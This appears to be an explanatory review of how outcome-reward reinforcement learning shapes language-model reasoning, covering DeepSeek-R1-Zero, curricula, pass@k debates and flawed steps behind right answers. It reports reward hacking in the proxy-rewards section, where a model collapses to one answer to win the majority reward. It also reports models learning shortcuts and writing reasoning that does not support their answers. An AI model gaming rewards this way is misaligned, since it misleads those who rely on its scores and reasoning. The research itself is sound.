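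If the starting model is poor enough, the reward can also steer it away from the best answer. In another example, the question is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model answers with two digits. Writing "1, 1" is always right, writing "2, 2" is right only when the question is 1, and a mixture is always wrong. Let p be the model's initial chance of writing 1 in each position. If it writes 1 first, it will be right with probability p, and if it writes 2 first, with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal when p is 1/3. A model that starts above 1/3 learns to write "1, 1", but one that starts below it learns to write "2, 2" and is right only half the time, even with unlimited data. Nobody has yet shown how to measure this kind of advantage in a real language model, which Barzilai and colleagues leave as an open problem.

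### When no attempt earns a reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, study problems that a model never solves. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a shuffled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten points each. Given the centre and the tip of one branch, the model had to write the whole path between them. A lucky guess is very unlikely because every point has to be correct. The model never succeeded during ordinary training.

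They tried four algorithms, three of which have features that should help when rewards are rare:

| Algorithm | What it does | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Compares whole attempts, like GRPO | All rewards were zero |
| VinePPO | Credits each step with the change in the chance of success, estimated from fresh attempts | The fresh attempts all failed too |
| Progress rewards | Does the same, but a different "prover" model makes the fresh attempts | Weak provers always failed; strong ones gave credit that didn't help |
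| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Rewards getting at least one of several attempts right | Huge penalties for failures made the output degenerate |

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. The same implementations learned a smaller version with three branches of three points, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training. In these tests, the methods improved the model only when it could already solve the task occasionally.

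Feedback on individual steps doesn't always help a model learn. The strong provers did supply a signal. One of them solved 65% of the hard graphs and gave non-zero credit to about half the steps. The model still didn't learn, and its output often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the prover's way of solving the problem was too different from the model's own.

Changing the data worked where changing the algorithm had not. When half the training graphs had five branches of five points, plain Dr. GRPO produced a model that solved about 85% of the hard ones. But two other easy sets failed:

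- With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then give up.
- With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections, and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs.

Both are shortcuts that earn full reward on the easy problems but are useless on the hard ones. Mixing all three easy sets with the hard set worked, so a designer doesn't need to know in advance which problems have the right difficulty.

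The failures may not have been permanent, since each run lasted at most 24 hours or 1,000 updates. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a large gap between difficulty levels causes a long plateau with almost no reward on the harder level, followed by a rapid rise. During the plateau, training on the easier problems keeps improving features the model will need for the harder ones. A researcher who stops training during the plateau can't tell whether the model would eventually have learned the harder problems.

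### Does this work for real maths problems?

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that adding easier problems to training can limit how many hard problems a model learns to solve. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved fewer than half the problems in a standard training set even with 32 attempts at each. They took 256 hard problems that the model almost never solved and mixed in 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The share of hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose quickly at first, but levelled off lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in still easier problems, which the model solved about 60% of the time, was worse.

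They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training tends to improve a model most where it already earns reward, and this gets in the way of progress elsewhere. In an experiment with one easy problem and one hard one, the easy problem held back learning on the hard one when the two were unrelated. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still took longer to learn the hard problem than it did without an easy one.

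The results probably disagree because they use "easy" in different senses. In the chain and graph experiments, the easy problems that helped needed the same procedure as the hard ones, with fewer steps. Qu and colleagues chose easy problems by success rate, and two maths problems can differ in difficulty because they need different ideas. Practising algebra won't necessarily help a model find a geometric construction. The theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues covers only difficulty that comes from the number of steps.

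Making the model's output more random didn't help much either. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in language models comes mainly from random token choices, and one early mistake can invalidate everything that follows. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for varied output and a looser limit on how far training can raise the probability of rare successes. Both made the output increasingly random without making many more hard problems solvable. Optimising for at least one success in k attempts didn't help, because when every attempt fails there is still nothing to reinforce.

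Their own method gives the model the opening of a correct solution, often written by a person, and tells it to continue from there. The reward still depends only on the final answer, and the model never trains to imitate the opening. The model practises with and without these openings, and what it learns with them carries over to solving problems without them. The method solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard training. On the AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competition sets, the trained model solved up to 58% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 48% before training.

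*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a related approach that works in rounds. In each round, the model first makes many attempts at problems to identify those at the limit of its ability. A teacher then supplies a few worked solutions for problems near or beyond that limit, and reinforcement learning trains the model to use the new patterns more reliably. The next round starts from the new limit.

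Both methods keep the outcome reward but no longer rely on it to discover the reasoning. They require someone to know at least the beginning of a solution. Where shorter versions of the same problem exist, they are easier to use because they require only correct answers.

### Outcome rewards can reduce variety

A model that has learned one way of solving problems may become less likely to try others. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem that the model has probability p of solving on each attempt contributes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to the expected number solved. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while a high pass@256 means it can occasionally solve a wide range of problems.

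Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) barely changed on two difficult benchmarks, rising from 37.3% to 37.7%. It became worse at finding rare solutions, as the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

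Their explanation is that most of the training goes into problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and that is its true success rate, the chance of 256 consecutive failures is about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can concentrate probability on the solutions that were already most likely. The share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3% during training. But a single success in eight attempts can be luck, so the true success rate may be much lower. If it is 1 in 1,000, the model has only a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

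A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. Chen and colleagues found that, after training, the model could solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

This seems to contradict the rule that an all-wrong group teaches nothing. The likely explanation is that their verifier gives −1 for a wrong answer. If the algorithm doesn't subtract the group average, training on a group of failures still makes those failures less likely and leaves more probability for other answers. That may help the model find a solution that was already within reach, but it doesn't steer the model toward one.

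Outcome rewards are only one cause of lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning at each stage of training, and found that much of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. On the GSM8K benchmark, imitating worked solutions left one model with only 36% of its original diversity. Models that went straight from basic training to reinforcement learning kept at least 71%, with a median of 94%. But in another model, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning removed a further 37% of the original diversity on GSM8K, as the reward concentrated the model's output on the dominant correct strategy. These figures measure differences in meaning, not the ability to solve problems, so they don't directly conflict with the decline in pass@256.

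*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely given. This could help when a problem has many plausible answers and the model keeps giving the same wrong one. It can do little for a two-chain puzzle, because the puzzle has only two possible answers and the model already gives both.

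## How much of the reasoning was in the model before the reward was applied?

Much of the reasoning was probably in the model before the reward was applied. The language models that improve most under an outcome reward could already check their work and switch approaches before training, and the reward mainly makes them do so more reliably. Researchers still disagree about whether it also gives models new abilities.

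### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best evidence that a reward for right answers is enough to produce deep reasoning comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues described it in *Nature* that September (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to continue text but had had no reinforcement learning. Developers usually fine-tuned such a model on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

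According to the preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward had two equally weighted parts: the usual outcome reward for a correct answer, and a format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

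The model's answers also grew longer, and it went back over its own work more often. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Part of this increase may be due to the longer answers. In a famous example, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning.

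The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of the model's "self-evolution". But they also doubled the maximum answer length at around step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the later increase in "wait".

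Memorised answers probably don't explain the high scores. DeepSeek removed about six million maths texts from the pretraining data because they shared a ten-word sequence with a test problem or its solution, though this filter can't catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better check because it took place after the training. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 75% of it. But it had also learned from worked examples of reasoning, so its score isn't due to the outcome reward alone.

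### Reflection without a reward

DeepSeek's researchers attribute much of their success to the base model. Its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a lot of written reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. The researchers think this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Their early attempts with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed. As the answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves, and their accuracy on AIME barely improved.

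Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 problems from MATH to check whether it reflected on its work before any reinforcement learning. They found a fair amount of reflection. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, for example, the model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reflected more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did, so the word "wait" is weak evidence of useful checking.

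Longer answers are ambiguous too, because GRPO can encourage length for a reason that has nothing to do with reasoning. The usual version divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1:

| Wrong answer | Length | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 tokens | −0.01 |
| Long | 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |

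GRPO divides by the length of the answer, so if one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, training discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. The model therefore tends to make its wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, to create Dr. GRPO. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers still grew longer as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once progress slowed, and wrong answers were much shorter. So the two divisions caused only part of the growth in that experiment. Nobody has measured how much of the growth they caused in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

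*DeepSeek-R1* also gives evidence that the reward improved reasoning. Alibaba released the maths model Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so it can't have learned to reason from o1's output. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

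This shows that the model didn't need to copy another reasoning model. It could still have learned to check and correct its work from textbooks and maths forums, where people do both. DeepSeek's earlier failure with a model of the same size also suggests that specialised maths pretraining made the difference. Liu and colleagues found direct evidence in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Reinforcement learning barely improved it at first, but helped much more after further pretraining on mathematical text.

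Part of a reported gain can also come from a badly chosen starting point. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several prompt formats, and then trained it with each. All the versions reached an average of about 40% on five maths benchmarks, given a suitable set of training questions, but they started from very different scores:

| Prompt format | Score before training | Gain on reaching 40% |
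|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen's own maths template | 24.2% | 16 points |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 7 points |

A researcher who used DeepSeek's template would credit reinforcement learning with a gain of 32 points, although 25 of them only recovered what the model had lost from using the template. This problem seems specific to Qwen. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered questions more readily with the template than without it, so its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% probably isn't inflated in this way.

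### Teaching the habits first

If reasoning habits in the base model matter this much, adding them to a model that lacks them should make the same reward more effective. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

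They gave identical training to two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low scores. After 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' writing:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting: dividing the problem into smaller ones.
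- Backward chaining: working from the target towards the given numbers.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama did. As Qwen rapidly improved, it also verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout.

The experimenters then "primed" Llama by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the primed Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the priming examples had empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length as the real reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so the improvement didn't come just from writing more.

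Priming a model with wrong solutions worked as well as priming it with right ones, as long as the solutions displayed the habits. A model can still learn from a wrong solution to check its attempts and try another approach when one fails. The reward then reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. In a Llama model primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two.

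So the reward strengthened reasoning habits that researchers had already supplied. As Gandhi and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful attempts. They also supplied the habits in a less task-specific way, by continuing Llama's pretraining on web mathematics selected and processed to emphasise them. This too let Llama improve as much as Qwen.

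Countdown is an unusually favourable test, though. The answer is a whole equation, and a program can check every operation in it. When a maths problem has a short numerical answer, less of the reasoning can be checked from the answer, so wrong examples might do more harm there.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

If a base model already has useful habits, even a meaningless reward might bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. These sometimes worked as well as correct rewards, but the striking gains were in Qwen's maths models, and Llama models generally didn't show them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that techniques that succeed in one model family often fail in others.

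The effect of a random reward is surprising because the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so its updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. They argue that this limit favours tokens the model was already likely to produce. A random reward can then strengthen an existing habit. Qwen's maths models often worked through problems by writing program code, which helped even though they couldn't run it.

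Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Almost any training might then help the model recall answers it had already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 questions when given only the first part, but couldn't do this with newer questions. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved performance. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen does best with no template because its pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers.

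The two explanations are compatible, and both mean that a Qwen model's higher score on an old maths benchmark is poor evidence that the reward taught it to reason. A researcher who wants to show that the reward taught reasoning should also train with random rewards, repeat the experiment in another model family, and use new problems. The correctness of the rewards did matter on the freshly generated problems, where recall couldn't help, so the results don't show that correct rewards are useless.

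### Does the reward add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts (k) increased and often overtook them.

Suppose, for example, that out of 100 problems, the base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the rest. After training, it always solves 60 of those 80 and never solves the other 40 problems, so it is far more reliable overall but hasn't learned to solve anything new. Its pass@1 has risen from 8% to 60%, while its pass@256 has fallen from almost 80% to 60%.

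*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives a criterion based on pass@k at large k. If the trained model scores no higher than the base model, training has only shifted probability among solutions the base model could already find. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts, training has extended the model's reasoning.

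One weakness of this criterion is that a model can get the right answer by luck. A program that picked AIME answers at random would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. A base model that guesses widely can therefore look more capable than it is. CoT-Pass@K, a proposed alternative, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. The result also depends on k. A language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a solution to almost any problem.

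Other researchers have replied that the models hadn't been trained for long enough. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that learning could continue. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. But the starting model had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so this experiment doesn't show that a reward can produce such reasoning in a model that lacks it.

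A different reply is that a new skill can be a new combination of old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences than it had practised. Fine-tuning on correct examples of the same combinations didn't have this effect. The model can't have encountered the combinations during pretraining, because the operations were invented.

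The graph experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh also seems to meet the criterion, because adding medium-sized graphs to the training let their model solve large ones it had failed to solve before. Here too, the skill involved many steps of the same kind, and the model could already do the shorter version occasionally.

### What changed in the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues still called it an open question whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They tried to measure what training had changed by combining a base model with its trained version.

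The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the test was 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At every token, both models calculated which token they considered most likely. If they agreed, the base model chose the next token in its usual way. If they disagreed, the trained model's favourite went in instead. This happened at only about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler interventions:

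| Who or what chose the tokens | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own favourite token wherever the two disagreed, after the same opening | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's favourite wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The single opening word "Alright" recovered about a third, presumably because it tends to precede careful discussion of the problem, whereas the base model often began calculating immediately.

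The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, since it generated 96% of the hybrid's text, but it lacked a reliable way to choose between directions at a few important points. In one example, it counted two families of solutions without accounting for their overlap, while the hybrid checked for overlap and got the right answer.

Choosing where and how to intervene wasn't trivial, because the trained model had to read everything written so far, and each intervention also affected what the base model wrote next. The hybrid's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Nor did power sampling, which makes the base model favour the texts to which it already assigns the highest probability. On the easier MATH-500 problems, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1%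 to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME.

These results fall between the two extremes in the dispute, since training did more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences but didn't have to teach it how to do mathematics. Training also reduced variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once, while the trained model solved only 61.4%. The main experiment used one small model whose accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, so its results may not hold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy rose by 62 points.

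### When the reward is scarce, wrong or missing

Rahman and colleagues asked which properties of a starting model allow it to learn when the reward provides little information. They compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, in three settings:

- Scarce data: training on as few as 8 problems, compared with up to 2,048.
- Noisy rewards: replacing some of the correct answers in the answer key with the wrong answer that the model gave most often.
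- Proxy rewards: using no answer key at all, and rewarding the model either for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts or for being confident.

In all cases, they chose problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so training always began with both successes and failures.

Eight maths problems were enough to produce large improvements in the Qwen models:

| Model | Steps until the training reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on hard science questions (points) |
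|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model generalises if its training reward rises slowly, and that one that quickly reaches the maximum has memorised the problems and has nothing more to learn from them. The comparison between Qwen and Llama supports this, but the two Qwen models don't fully fit the pattern, since the one whose reward levelled off sooner gained slightly more on MATH-500. The Llama model had also already learned to follow instructions, whereas a base model may gain partly by learning to present its answer properly.

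Results with noisy rewards followed a similar pattern. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the answer key was wrong. The Llama models got worse once half the answers were wrong, and the Qwen models did too on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate regardless of how many answers were wrong, so Llama was learning false answers about as easily as true ones.

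Proxy rewards failed in most cases. Rewarding confidence always made performance collapse. Rewarding agreement with the majority helped only the Qwen models with extra maths pretraining. Another Qwen model improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, having moved towards giving a single answer every time. This is a simple form of reward hacking, because a model can earn the reward by consistently giving the same wrong answer.

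### Faithful reasoning and varied reasoning

In mathematics, Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a failure to explore enough different solutions doesn't seem to explain why Llama failed. Rahman and colleagues measured variety by having a language model group each problem's answers by meaning, then calculating how evenly the answers were spread across the groups.

The difference was that Llama's correct answers in mathematics were much less likely to be faithful than Qwen's. An answer counts as faithful here if the reasoning contains the information needed to justify it and is logically consistent with it. A language model also made this judgement.

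This helps explain the fast, useless learning. Rewarding a right answer that follows from the reasoning also strengthens steps that can help with other problems. But if the reasoning doesn't support the answer, the reward strengthens the answer and some irrelevant text, and having many different irrelevant texts doesn't help.

Faithfulness alone predicted success only in mathematics. In science, nearly all the models had high rates of faithful answers, and on the graph puzzles the Llama and Qwen models had similar rates. In all three subjects, the models that learned best gave a greater variety of faithful answers, meaning they could justify an answer in several different ways.

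The judge counted written reasoning as "faithful" if it supported the answer, without checking whether the model had used that reasoning to reach the answer.

To find out whether better preparation would help, Rahman and colleagues took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and prepared it in four ways. Half the versions first had further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. All of them then had supervised fine-tuning on the same 43,500 problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution. Reinforcement learning came last:

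| Preparation | Gain with 8 problems | Gain with 70% wrong answers | Gain with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | None | None | None |
| Full reasoning | Modest | None | Modest |
| Maths text, then final solutions | None | Modest | None |
| Maths text, then full reasoning | Largest | Largest | Largest |

Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the model's answers more faithful, and the training reward then took longer to level off. The extra maths text helped most when combined with this fine-tuning. On its own, the text couldn't make up for examples without reasoning, even though it used about fifty times as many tokens as the fine-tuning. Researchers have also used fine-tuning of this kind to make a model's answers depend more on its written steps.

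The standard instruction-tuned Llama, which Rahman and colleagues included for comparison, didn't improve in any of the three settings. This is hard to reconcile with its 10.8-point gain from eight problems in the earlier experiment. The later runs allowed longer answers, which may have affected the results.

The intervention is better evidence than the comparison between model families, because all four versions began as the same model, but it doesn't prove that faithfulness was the cause. Examples with full reasoning also teach a model to write at length, check its work and use particular mathematical methods, and any of these could help it learn from a weak reward. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, examples with checking and backtracking helped even when the solutions were wrong, which suggests that these habits explain part of the benefit.

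## If the final answer is right, are the steps right?

A right answer makes correct steps more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Researchers have found flawed reasoning behind 3% to more than 80% of right answers, depending on the model, the subject and the strictness of the judge. An outcome reward usually favours valid reasoning on average, but it stops doing so once a model can reach the right answer just as reliably without such reasoning.

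Suppose a museum charges adults £12 and children half price, and a model has to work out the cost for two adults and four children. The right calculation is 2 × 12 + 4 × 6 = 48. The model writes:

> There are four adults, and 4 × 12 = 48. Children go free, so the total is £48.

The first mistake adds £24 for two extra adults, and the second leaves out the £24 for the children, so the answer is right and the reward is 1. If a third adult joined the group, the right answer would be £60, but a model that again confused adults with children and charged nothing for the children would still write £48.

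### Checking the steps by hand

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first careful comparison of training on answers and training on steps. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and school-level problems from GSM8K.

The training method was expert iteration. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the experimenters kept those with the right final answer, and the model trained on them. The improved model then wrote new solutions, and so on for up to five rounds. This works like an outcome reward because it selects solutions by their final answers. Another version of the model instead learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. In the test, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

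People then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model and marked the first major mistake. They counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach a correct solution. The trace error rate is the share of right answers with at least one such step:

| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong answers | Trace errors among right answers (range) |
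|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Human solutions, then answer reward | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |
| Answer reward | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human solutions, then answer reward | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
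| Human solutions, then step reward | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The models in the first two rows had almost the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained with the answer reward made trace errors more often. The answer reward needs only a few tokens of human input per problem, while a worked solution needs hundreds.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low trace error rate requires either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback. They compare a rate of 12.4%, their best for a model trained directly on final answers, with 3.8% for the model trained with step rewards. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of step rewards, because the first model had seen only five worked examples, in its prompt, while the second had already learned from thousands of human solutions. A model that learned from the same solutions and was then trained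 on final answers had a trace error rate of 3.7%. So good examples and a reward model to pick among solutions were enough to remove most of the errors.

The raters also disagreed a lot. The lower end of each range counts only solutions that both raters faulted, and the upper end counts solutions that either one faulted. For the model with 12.4%, both raters faulted only about one in eleven of the solutions that either one faulted, so many of these mistakes must have been debatable.

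Some wrong steps did not affect the calculation. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote "there are 2 days in a day", which would confuse a pupil, but it then correctly multiplied six by two.

### A reward model that learned to check steps

An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right. During training, every step in an attempt gets the label "correct" if the attempt ended in the right answer and "incorrect" otherwise. A process reward model learns from labels for the individual steps, in this case assigned by people.

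The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the kind of label it was trained on, which marks every step by whether the final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the final answer and comparing. The training labels probably contribute too. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, all the earlier steps are labelled "incorrect", even though nothing in them indicates that a mistake is coming. The model's best guess for a sound step is therefore "correct", which matches the human label.

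This made a difference when the experimenters used the outcome reward model for training. Instead of keeping every solution with the right answer, they kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The resulting model had a trace error rate of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for a model trained the other way from the same starting point. Neither model needed step labels. So labels for final answers can improve the steps more if they are first used to train a model to recognize promising solutions.

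Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not work in other subjects. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label are similar. If bad steps often led to good results, an outcome reward model would learn to give those steps high scores.

### Why an outcome reward might be enough

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers does improve reasoning, and that pass@k conceals the improvement because base models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K instead. If s of n attempts have both a right answer and a correct chain of thought, then

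CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − s, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. The result is the chance that K attempts, drawn at random from the n, include at least one that is right for the right reasons. Of the four answers to 17 × 24 in the first table of this article, two are right but only one has valid steps. With K = 2, pass@k is 83% and CoT-Pass@K is 50%.

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that invalid reasoning does. With a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

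valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

invalid reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes valid reasoning more likely. Suppose that 20% of attempts are valid, that valid attempts succeed 90% of the time and that invalid ones succeed 30% of the time. The average advantage is then about +0.97 for valid reasoning and −0.24 for invalid reasoning. This is the same idea as the task-advantage ratio of Barzilai and colleagues, applied to a whole attempt instead of a single step.

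The key assumption is that α is greater than β. This seems safe for hard problems whose answers are difficult to guess. It fails if a model has memorised the answer, because the model will then be right whatever reasoning it writes, so α and β will be equal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model may also have learned false associations that happen to give right answers, and that training could strengthen them.

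Even when the assumption holds, the theorem is only about averages. In the example above, suppose a tenth of all attempts use a shortcut that works 80% of the time, while the other invalid attempts succeed only 23% of the time. Invalid reasoning still succeeds 30% of the time overall, so the theorem applies. But the shortcut does much better than the group average of 42%, so its average advantage is about +0.77, and training will strengthen it along with the valid reasoning.

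The proof also works for any feature that right answers have more often than wrong ones, not just for correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues themselves use it to explain why answers grow longer during training. Long answers are right more often than short ones, so rewarding right answers also rewards length.

### What happened in training

To test their view, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a GRPO-like method. As Yue and colleagues had found, the base model caught up on pass@k as the number of attempts grew. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data cutoff. The benefit was less apparent on two easier maths benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many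 physics problems.

They then repeated the training themselves to see when the reasoning improved. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first few training steps, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can make reasoning more valid as well as producing more right answers.

But the improvement was slow and incomplete. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues expected β to fall as training removed lucky successes, but it must have been high on these questions, because a model that is almost always right must also be right in most of its flawed attempts. Once every attempt at a question is right, further training on that question can't correct the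 flaws.

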